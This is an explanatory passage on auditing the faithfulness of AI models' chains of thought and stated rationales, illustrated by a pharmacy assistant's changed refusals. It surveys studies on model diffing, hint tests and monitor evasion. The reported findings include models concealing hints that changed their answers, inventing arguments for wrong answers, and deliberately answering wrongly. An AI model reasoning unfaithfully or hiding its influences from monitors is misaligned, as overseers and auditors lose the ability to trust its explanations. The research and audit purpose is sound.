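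Broad labels for a style of reasoning can be even less reliable. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators classified the reasoning style of 34 responses from each of two models with the same base. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for the model that reasons at length before answering and 0.15 for the other. Much of the disagreement was over whether a trace was "formal" or "mixed", and a simpler scheme raised kappa for the first model to 0.48.

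Kaplan argues that using the same judge before and after an update makes its biases cancel. This works if the judge makes the same errors on both versions. Suppose 60% of each version's refusals mention the drug interaction, but the judge misses 20% of the mentions in the old version's wording and 5% in the new version's. It will report 48% for the old version and 57% for the new, a 9-point rise even though the true rate did not change. The pharmacy can check for this by having a person label a sample from each version and comparing the judge's error rates on the two samples.

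A judge that sees two texts together may also favour whichever comes first. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) has each judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and records a tie if the verdict depends on the order. Choosing the order at random for each pair requires half as many comparisons. The judge's preference for a position then adds noise but doesn't consistently favour either version.

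### When users see only a summary

The pharmacy may not have its model's full chain of thought to compare. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists how much reasoning the main providers showed in March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave the raw reasoning in both their apps and their APIs. Anthropic gave it through the API but showed a summary in the app. OpenAI and Google gave summaries in both places, and xAI showed a summary in the app and nothing through the API.

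Reasoning summaries can be missing as well as incomplete. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 human-rights cases with three different prompts. The summary was empty in 50% of cases with one prompt, 20% with another and 7% with the third, although the model averaged between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning. The researchers did not evaluate the summaries because they considered them compressed, possibly unfaithful and therefore too unreliable to score.

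If the pharmacy compares summaries anyway, it should count empty ones separately. A reason that appears in 60% of the non-empty summaries would appear in 30% of all cases if half the summaries were empty, and in 56% if only 7% were. A prompt update that changes how often summaries are empty could look like a change of reasons. So could an update to the software that writes the summaries, even if the model and its reasoning stayed the same. Explanations that the model writes in its visible reply avoid both problems, provided the pharmacy asks both versions for them in the same way.

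### Searching for unexpected differences

Counting reasons works best when someone knows which reasons to look for. Model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models' outputs or internals, can find differences that nobody listed in advance. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that needs only the models' responses. They gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and collected one response per prompt from each.

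A language model reads each pair of responses and lists the differences, noting which response shows each property more strongly. The software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as notes on the same subject. It then represents the meaning of each note numerically and clusters similar notes. The language model summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".

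In the last step, if most of the notes in a cluster attribute the property to model A, the hypothesis is that A shows it more. The pipeline drops any cluster in which the leading model has less than 65% of the notes. For example, if A is wordier in 60 notes and B is wordier in 40, the pipeline produces no hypothesis about wordiness.

Kempf and colleagues then test the surviving hypotheses on 500 prompts that played no part in producing them. A judge sees a hypothesis h and the two responses to prompt i, without knowing which model the hypothesis favours. The verdict J is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the predicted model's response, −1 if it is stronger in the other's, and 0 if the judge can't assign it to either. With n prompts, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

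f(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

acc(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour separates the two responses, and accuracy measures how often it points to the right model when it does. An earlier score combined them in a way equivalent to f × (2 × acc − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but is right only 55% of the time. An auditor would want to tell these two cases apart, which the combined score alone does not allow.

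One test used a small Qwen model that had received extra training on risky financial advice. The pipeline's hypothesis that this model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%) and had 100% accuracy. A judge guessing at random would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 tries. The pipeline's output also showed that the retrained model's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

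A second test used a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The pipeline missed this assumption but reported that responses had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes factually wrong, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the WildChat prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and Kempf and colleagues found no response that stated it outright. The pharmacy would have a similar problem if it ran the pipeline on general conversations, because few of them would involve two medicines.

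The pipeline also compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, and found several differences that Google had not documented. One was that the preview used tables more often, which a direct count confirmed (13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%). The share of responses with typeset equations also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%. These findings are reliable, but they concern formatting. Applied to rationales, the same pipeline could report many differences in layout unless someone instructed it to look for differences in the reasons.

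Kempf and colleagues compared this pipeline with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. In this variant, a third model reads both models' responses, and the autoencoder is applied to this reader, not to the models being compared. It shows which of the reader's features each set of responses activates more often. The two pipelines did about equally well on accuracy and frequency, and both missed the assumption about gender, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were more literal. For example, the simpler pipeline reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder variant reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text.

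### Checking the descriptions

A pipeline that proposes many differences will propose some false ones. If it tests 100 differences that don't exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about five will pass. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, correct for this by making the test stricter as the number of proposed differences grows, to keep the expected share of false findings to 5%. They also use all the responses to a given prompt only for proposing differences or only for testing them, since otherwise a proposed difference could pass by fitting near-copies of the responses that suggested it. To test the method, they instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The method recovered the persona in every run, using prompts on unrelated subjects.

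VibeCheck, on which Kempf and colleagues modelled their simpler pipeline, tests whether its descriptions can tell the two models apart. A language model proposes contrasts such as "formal or friendly", two judges apply them to new pairs of responses, and the system drops contrasts on which the judges' agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.2. The remaining contrasts identified whether a response came from Llama 3 or from one of two rival models about 80% of the time. Running VibeCheck again can produce different contrasts, so a difference that appears in only one run is less reliable.

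*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses a more demanding test. A language model is given the description of the differences and one model's outputs, and has to predict the other model's outputs. For pairs of decision trees (simple classifiers) that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the predictions were up to 80% accurate, but copying the first model's outputs would be right 75% to 80% of the time. Accuracy on the cases where the models disagree is more informative, because copying always fails there. In one set of tests with another type of classifier, it was 64%. The pharmacy could test its own findings the same way, by checking whether someone who has read them can predict which questions the new version will decline.

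*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for differences in how well two models predict existing text. It uses a sparse autoencoder to group words by context, then finds groups to which one model assigns higher probabilities. A group can be as narrow as the "were" in "if you were". But the method needs the models' word probabilities, and it doesn't examine what either model would write in reply to a question.

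### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss a behaviour that few of the prompts trigger, as it did with the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts to look for differences between two other models. An agent can request up to five samples at a time from both models and has at most ten turns. It starts by assuming the models are identical, and must finish by reporting either a difference, with evidence, or that it found none. The team ran 50 agents on each pair of models, each starting from a different prompt.

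Some of the differences concerned refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to help with serious violence, while Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and gave a helpline only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied and otherwise explained its refusal in detail. The team had another model pick out the most interesting findings and spot-checked the results, so these examples show what the agents can find but not how reliable a typical report is.

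Like Kaplan, the team checked for false alarms by comparing a model with itself, and the agents seldom reported a difference. The same check would be just as useful for the pharmacy, which could split 200 rationales from the old version at random into two sets. If its judge finds several "new reasons" in one set, the pharmacy should fix the judging before it compares versions.

In another test, the team gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words. The agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one successful run, the agent reported that the model answered short English prompts in French and switched to English at around 180 characters. The condition matters a lot when explaining a changed refusal. It would be true to say that the pharmacy assistant's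 new version declines more medicine questions, but that doesn't show whether the trigger is mentioning a blood-pressure tablet, mentioning any two medicines or using the word "may".

The agents, which could question both models, did better than similar ones that could question only the altered model. They had an advantage on subtle changes, such as responses about 10% longer than normal or different indentation in Python code. In one case, the agent with two models reported that one indented code by four spaces and the other by two, but missed that this difference appeared only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with one model reported that the model's stories kept naming dogs and cats "Barnaby". Without a second model for comparison, it couldn't tell that the name was unrelated to the change. The agents also examined the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Like the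 pipelines of Kempf and colleagues, they found side effects of its training but missed the assumption.

Most of these methods compared responses and left the models' reasoning out:

| Work | What it compared |
|---|---|
| Kempf and colleagues | Responses |
| Pope and colleagues | Responses |
| Google DeepMind | Responses, with the models' reasoning hidden from the agent |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Responses, including written-out solutions to maths problems |
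| Doda and colleagues | Predictions of simple classifiers, not language models |
| Tjuatja and Neubig | Probabilities assigned to existing text |
| Zhang and Yang | Scores and written justifications |
| Guo | Ratings and written reviews |

Kempf and colleagues call comparing models' reasoning a promising next use for model diffing. One difficulty is that two models may be easy to tell apart even when their reasons don't differ. In its maths test, VibeCheck identified which of two models had written a correct step-by-step solution 97% of the time, but it relied largely on headings, tone and the amount of detail.

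### Comparing chains of thought

Chen and colleagues designed a method called LOT for comparing chains of thought, which can run to more than 20,000 tokens. A language model reads two chains of thought on the same question, one from each model being compared, and describes features that distinguish them. It then marks where those features occur in other chains, and a simple statistical classifier learns from these marks to identify which model wrote each chain. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the language model examines that pair for features it missed.

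They applied LOT to 24,444 chains of thought from 12 open models, on problems in science, mathematics and coding. LOT distinguished the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest 80% to 93% of the time using only which features were present. Counting how often each feature occurred raised accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points. On hard problems, models seemed to use similar strategies but at different rates, which resembles the pharmacy's reweighted reason. LOT did worse on models that were close in size or had the same base. Successive versions of a product are often related in this way, so their reasoning may be harder to tell apart than that of the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

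Some of the differences would not show up in the answers. Two models both solved about 98% of one set of coding problems, but one spent more steps working through examples and the other spent more analysing the inputs. Another model, whose reasoning training had used only coding data, wrote Python functions for 20% of the problems in a maths set. A general-purpose model of the same size used code for 2% of them, and only when the question contained code.

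LOT stops adding features once it can tell the models apart, so it may leave out real differences. If nearly all the pharmacy's new rationales mentioned the policy and the old ones didn't, the classifier could tell them apart by that feature alone, and LOT might never list the drug interaction. When explaining a changed response, it would be safer to keep looking for differences after the classifier succeeds.

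Some researchers start with a fixed list of categories, which makes results easier to compare across studies but can miss anything not on the list. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) scores human and model reasoning on 28 elements, such as breaking a problem into parts, and measures how each element differs between correct and incorrect reasoning. The differences in humans and the differences in models had a correlation of 0.62 when each element's strength was measured relative to the length of the text, but only 0.29 when it was measured as a share of the total. The choice of measure can change how alike two reasoners appear. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) instead derives its categories from the reasoning itself. The goal is a set that people can understand and that covers every kind of step with as little overlap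 as possible.

Categories also let researchers compare the order of steps. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that after proposing an approach, DeepSeek-R1 proposed another in the next step with a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) comes closer to comparing versions, because it pairs reasoning models with related models that lack the same reasoning training. It found more conversational behaviour in the reasoning models' traces, even after allowing for their greater length.

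Most of these categories describe how a model reasons, not what it counts as a reason. If the pharmacy learnt that its new model considers more alternatives before deciding, it still wouldn't know whether the model had mentioned the policy or the drug interaction. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, turned chains of thought into diagrams of how the steps depend on one another, removed the text, and trained a network to judge the steps from the diagram alone. The network recognised 66.5% of the redundant steps but only 7.9% of those that another model had labelled as hallucinated. A comparison based on structure alone would probably miss that a new version had started citing a nonexistent rule.

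## Testing whether a stated reason influenced the response

The new version's rationales mention the drug interaction in 70% of its refusals. The pharmacy can first test whether the interaction influenced those refusals using only the new version. It could change the question and see whether the response and the rationale change too, or change the chain of thought and see whether the response changes accordingly. It could also ask logically linked questions and look for stated reasons that can't all be true.

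### Editing the question

If the interaction influences the refusals, the model should refuse less often when the pharmacy replaces the blood-pressure tablet in the input with a medicine that doesn't interact with ibuprofen. This is a counterfactual edit, which changes one fact and leaves the rest of the input the same.

The pharmacy has to choose the edit carefully. Deleting the tablet would remove the interaction, but it would also leave only one medicine in the question, and the new model may have learnt to decline any question that names two. So the pharmacy tries both edits and runs each question 200 times. It might get either of these sets of results:

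| Second medicine in the question | Refusals if the interaction matters | Refusals if naming two medicines is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure tablet | 80% | 80% |
| Hay-fever tablet with no interaction | 35% | 78% |
| None | 30% | 30% |

The next step is to check whether enough rationales mention the interaction. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula for this that epidemiologists call the excess fraction. If an outcome occurs at a rate p₁ when a factor is present and p₀ when it is absent, the factor influenced at least this share of the responses with that outcome:

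R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If refusals fall from 80% to 35%, R is 56%, so the interaction influenced at least 90 of the 160 refusals. The rationales for 112 refusals mention the interaction, so these could include all 90. If only 32 had mentioned it, at least 58 of the refusals it influenced would have had rationales that left it out.

R is a minimum, because the interaction may also have influenced refusals that would have happened without it. The formula assumes that other causes produce refusals no more often when the factor is present than when it is absent. It also applies only to the whole set of responses, because the experiment doesn't identify which of the 160 refusals would have occurred anyway. A model that cited every fact in every rationale would always pass the test.

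If refusals fall only to 78%, R is 2.5%, although 70% of the rationales cite the interaction. This would cast doubt on the stated reason but wouldn't prove it false, since the model might decline one question because of the interaction and the other for a different reason. The pharmacy could still conclude that teaching the assistant about harmless combinations is unlikely to reduce refusals.

Bürger and colleagues applied the method to medical diagnosis. They gave small open models descriptions of thyroid patients, removed one sentence at a time, and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought for each description they analysed. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses they examined, and a note about a thyroxine query influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason.

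### Adding a hint

A counterfactual edit tests a factor that is already in the question. A hint test adds one:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the one in the cue.
4. Count how many of those rationales mention the cue.

The result is the report rate, the share of influenced responses whose rationale mentions the factor that influenced them. As before, each version of the question needs repeated runs.

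Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

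Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of two models that write long chains of thought. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A, or made-up metadata containing the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

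If a model fails a hint test, its rationales left out something that changed its answers. The reasons it did give may still be true, and may also have affected the answers. If it passes, it mentioned that cue, which is only weak evidence of whether it would mention a different one. The pharmacy could add "my doctor thinks this is fine" to its question and find that the assistant always mentions the doctor, without learning whether the assistant would mention the customer's age.

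### Report rates in 2026

Closed models still often fail to mention hints they were given. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three of them on medical questions with wrong hints added. Claude switched to the hinted answer 77% of the time, ChatGPT 72% and Gemini 82%. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

The report rate also depends on where the cue comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt revealed which side the user favoured, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as an email search. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from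 which the model had to infer it. A judge checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool, even though the cue's text was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The figure for OLMo may be too high. OLMo seldom followed cues from tools, so more of its answers that took the user's side may have done so by coincidence, leaving no tailoring to report. The models also stated this less often when they had to infer the user's preference.

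Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues measured how often each model followed the preference without reporting it, and compared the rates for tool cues and user messages. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two rates for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because they followed cues in user messages without reporting them more often than before.

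This matters for the pharmacy if its assistant looks up a customer's record with a tool before replying. A hint test that puts every cue in the customer's message could overstate how complete the assistant's rationales are when the decisive fact comes from the record.

### What counts as reporting a cue

Someone has to decide whether a rationale reports the cue, and the report rate depends heavily on how they decide. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where the answer had changed to match a hint. He scored the same chains in three ways. One was a search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Another used the same search and sent any chain without a match to a panel of three language models. The last asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason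 for the answer. These are the percentages that each method counted as faithful:

| Model | Text patterns | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |

When Sonnet is the judge instead of the panel, Qwen3.5-27B falls from first to seventh of the 12 models, and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scores far above the 39% that Anthropic reported, but the scoring may not explain the whole difference because the two studies also used different prompts and releases of the model.

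Most of the disagreement is over chains in which the model mentions a hint and then claims to have worked the answer out independently. Typically, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that its own analysis also gives B. The pattern search counts this as reporting the hint. Sonnet doesn't, because the hint appears to be incidental. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the panel method counted 883 chains as faithful that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted only two as faithful that the panel method rejected.

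Both judgements are defensible but incomplete, because the chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion and also denies that it had any influence. That denial is doubtful, since the answer changed to B only when the opinion was in the prompt. The pharmacy would do better to count such cases separately, as Bürger and colleagues did. Their judge distinguished between facts that a chain of thought didn't mention, facts it only restated and facts it used in its reasoning. They needed the middle category because models often copy out all the patient's details before starting on the diagnosis.

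Small choices in the scoring can also affect the results. *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same three panel models and showed them only 4,000 characters of each chain, or about 700 words, so they couldn't credit a model for mentioning a hint outside that excerpt. If the pharmacy compares report rates before and after an update, it therefore has to score both versions the same way and check whether a second method ranks them the same way.

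### Editing the chain of thought

Researchers can also test whether the reasoning text itself affects the response. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer stopped changing early, the later sentences probably came after it was settled. They also tested whether the answer changed when they inserted mistakes into the reasoning or reworded it. The reasoning text strongly affected the answer on some tasks and had little effect on others.

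The pharmacy could try this on one of the new version's refusals. Suppose the chance of refusing is 30% at the start of the chain of thought and 85% after the sentence about the drug interaction. The pharmacy could delete that sentence, let the model continue without it, and see whether refusals become rarer. If they do, the sentence influenced the response. If the chance was already 85% before the model wrote anything, the reasoning probably didn't determine the response. This test requires access to the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited one, which many commercial services don't offer. It can't work on a post-hoc explanation, because that comes after the response.

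A sentence in the chain of thought can influence the response without showing what led the model to write it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined hint tests with a measure of the model's confidence in its final answer after each step. In some distilled models, which learn from the written reasoning of a stronger model, confidence in the hinted answer rose over the chain of thought, although the hint was never mentioned. The reasoning was guiding the model to the answer without including its source. In models trained directly to reason, confidence in the hinted answer was often high from the start and stayed high, even when the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Those chains correctly identified a cause of the answer but seemed to have little effect on it.

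If a response changes when the pharmacy edits the reasoning, the pharmacy has found a step that led to the response, but it still has to find out what produced that step. If the response doesn't change, the stated reason may be accurate anyway. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning a model writes after the outcome is settled can correctly describe how the outcome came about.

Inserting false statements can also produce misleading results, because a model that normally relies on its stated reasoning may still answer correctly. The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* illustrates this with a thought experiment. An experimenter takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before you name the main language of Paris. If you say "French", you are correct, but the experimenter records that your answer didn't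 follow from your reasoning. Similarly, if the pharmacy changed the chain of thought to say that ibuprofen has no effect on blood-pressure tablets, a well-informed model might still refuse because the statement is false. Deleting the original sentence instead avoids making the model contradict either its reasoning or the facts, although the model may write the sentence again.

### Asking linked questions

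Researchers can use contradictory answers to detect an unfaithful rationale, without planting a hint or editing the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. They sampled ten responses to each question.

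In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It said no in 198 of 200 responses, and in one chain of thought it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. With the places swapped, it still said no in 126 of 200 responses. This time, it argued in one chain of thought that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Either argument might convince a reader who saw only one question, but a model that consistently applied the first argument would have answered yes to the second question.

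Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that whole group of questions, such as all those about which film came out later, had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. When the researchers took more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so chance explains some of the flags but not most.

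A model might contradict itself even when its stated reasons are the real ones, because rewording a question might cause it to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all the contradictions, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards yes or no inside a model before it began to reason. They don't regard the matter as settled.

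The pharmacy could ask "May I take ibuprofen with my tablet?" and "Should I avoid ibuprofen with my tablet?" Both are requests for individual medication advice. If the assistant usually declines the first and cites the ban, but usually answers the second with a yes, the stated ban can't be what decides its responses. The assistant may be following a narrower rule that allows warnings but not reassurance, in which case the rationale omits the distinction that decides the response.

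If the assistant declines both, the test hasn't refuted its stated reason. But a model that declines any question naming two medicines would also decline both, so this result alone doesn't show that the ban influenced either response.

### How serious the problem is

Researchers cannot check any of these tests against a known correct answer, because nobody has a full record of how a large model reached its response. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats current measures as proxies and recommends using several. Without such a record, researchers can also accept the same results and still disagree about how far to trust a chain of thought.

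Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless someone has verified it separately. To count as faithful, they say, the reasoning must be sound, the answer must depend on it, and it must disclose all the relevant causes. They are worried because people already rely on such text. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the text as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

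The essay with the Paris example replies that this kind of evidence shows less than people assume. People also leave out many of the influences on their decisions, and a complete list would be impossibly long. On this view, a model that doesn't mention a hint has given an incomplete account, but the reasoning it did write may still be worth reading. The essay's author later withdrew part of the description of Turpin's experiment but kept the conclusion.

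In later experiments, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learnt to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Often they also made up an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint points to fish as a cancer risk, and a model that has learnt otherwise argues at length for that option. Its chain of thought would mislead a reader about both the cause of the answer and the cancer risk from fish.

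How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the pharmacy adds "I'm 72" to the ibuprofen question, refusals rise from 80% to 95%, and no rationale mentions age. A pharmacist checking the medical content might not mind the omission, since the drug interaction is real whatever the customer's age. But it would matter a great deal to a manager checking whether the assistant treats older customers differently, and to anyone trying to explain why it refuses them more often.

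Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They accept that unfaithful reasoning is an important problem when auditing a model for bias, but they focus on catching severe misbehaviour as it happens. They argue that a model will find it hard to hide its reasoning if the task is too difficult to do without writing that reasoning down. An ordinary hint gives the answer away, so the model can use it without any written reasoning.

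*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated their experiment on 11 models. Simple hints stated the answer, while complex ones required a calculation to find it, such as adding two numbers that stood for letters, dividing by four and converting the remainder into an answer letter. The study compared how often models chose the hinted wrong answer without disclosing the hint with how often they chose that answer when given no hint. With simple hints, the first rate was higher by between 3 percentage points (for two of the models) and 38 (for GPT-5.5). With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent concealment may have occurred because OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning.

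A follow-up experiment suggests that necessity isn't the only reason models report a hint. Some models usually wrote out their working even for calculations they could do without writing anything down. Dhoot considers this good news for now, but warns that the habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues tested the argument about necessity. They limited their thyroid results to cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. The model needed the reasoning in these cases, but it still almost never gave the patient's sex as a reason.

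They then checked whether the patient's sex affected the diagnosis after the reasoning was done. They took chains of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and added that fact to the prompt at the point where the model's answer settled. This had only about 7% of the effect of including it from the start, so most of its influence must have gone through the reasoning, by changing what the model wrote about other things. The researchers found unreported influences in four models, but the largest had 31 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

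The two sets of results are compatible. A model has to work out a coded hint before using it, and that work tends to appear in the text. But a patient's sex can influence the model's reasoning about hormone levels without the model reasoning about sex directly. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reporting becomes reliable only when a factor takes many consecutive steps to process, though they haven't tested this.

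The pharmacy can test whether the new version needs its chain of thought to refuse by making it respond without one. If it still declines the ibuprofen question about 80% of the time, it doesn't need the reasoning, and the argument from necessity offers no assurance about the stated rationale. That result seems likely for such a short question. The argument would be stronger if a customer listed nine medicines and a set of kidney results, because the assistant would probably have to work through the combinations in writing. Even then, the customer's age or writing style could influence the response without appearing in the chain of thought, and the pharmacy would have to test for those influences by editing the question.

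## When the new version reports its reasons differently

Among the pharmacy's refusals, the share of rationales that mention the drug interaction rose from 20% with the old version to 70% with the new one. The interaction may now influence more refusals, or it may influence as many as before and the update made the model more likely to mention it. Both may also have changed, and counting mentions can't distinguish these possibilities.

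The relation between the two is

m = u r + (1 − u) f

where m is how often rationales mention a factor, u is how often the factor influences the response, r is the report rate, and f is how often rationales mention the factor when it had no influence. Suppose f is zero for both versions, and the other quantities are these:

| Version | Influence (u) | Report rate (r) | Mentions (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
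| Old | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| New | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Mentions rose by half although influence fell. At the old report rate, mentions would have dropped to 6%. Influence can also change without changing the share of responses that mention it. If influence doubled from 30% to 60% while the report rate halved from 50% to 25%, mentions would stay at 15%.

In the pharmacy's new version, replacing the blood-pressure tablet with one that doesn't interact with ibuprofen cut refusals from 80% to 35%, so u, the share of the original refusals that the interaction influenced, is at least 56%. Suppose the same edit cuts the old version's refusals from 10% to 5%, which puts its u at 50% or more. If the true values are close to these minimums, the interaction influenced a similar share of refusals in both versions. The small increase would have raised the mention rate by less than 3 points if the new version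 reported its reasons as the old one did. Nearly all of the 50-point rise would then come from a change in what the model writes about the interaction.

The old version refuses so rarely that this estimate needs many runs. With 200 runs of each question, the fall from 10% to 5% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. With 2,000 runs of each, the interval around that 50% reduction would still run from about 37% to 60%.

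### Hint tests on both versions

A hint test gives the experimenter control over the factor, which makes it easier to estimate u and r separately. The pharmacy would run the same test on both versions, with and without the hint, and might get these results:

| Version | Hinted answer, without hint | Hinted answer, with hint | Share of the latter that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 40% | 10% |
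| New | 21% | 30% | 15% |

The excess fraction gives u, the share of hinted answers that the hint influenced. This share is (40 − 20) / 40 = 50% for the old version and (30 − 21) / 30 = 30% for the new one. If f is zero, dividing the mentions by u gives report rates of 20% and 50%, as in the earlier example.

These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. The excess fraction is a minimum, so if f is zero, the report rate is a maximum. But f, the fraction of responses not influenced by the hint that mention it anyway, may not be zero. If f is 10% for the new version, its report rate is (0.15 − 0.7 × 0.1) / 0.3, or 27%, and if f is 21%, the report rate is close to zero. Counting mentions among responses that didn't give the hinted answer gives a rough estimate of f, but some models mention a hint in order to reject it, which would make this estimate too high.

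Chance also distorts the report rate when a hint has little effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at OpenAI that sample 30 responses to each question with the hint and 30 without. If the hint does nothing, roughly half the questions will still show a small increase in hinted answers. Those answers look like responses that the hint influenced but whose rationales don't mention it, so they lower the report rate.

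Keeping only the questions with a large measured effect would create a different error. Some would qualify by luck, and the same lucky samples would then inflate the estimate. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question qualifies and the other 40% to measure it. This correction overturned one of their earlier results, in which a model had seemed to get worse during training at revealing in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers on purpose. With the new method, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, because the model had mostly stopped giving wrong answers on purpose and so had little to report.

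The same thing could happen with any update that makes a model better at resisting hints. The responses that hints still influence may also come from different questions, perhaps harder ones, so a fair comparison of report rates uses only questions where the hint influences both versions' answers.

### Four stages of one model's training

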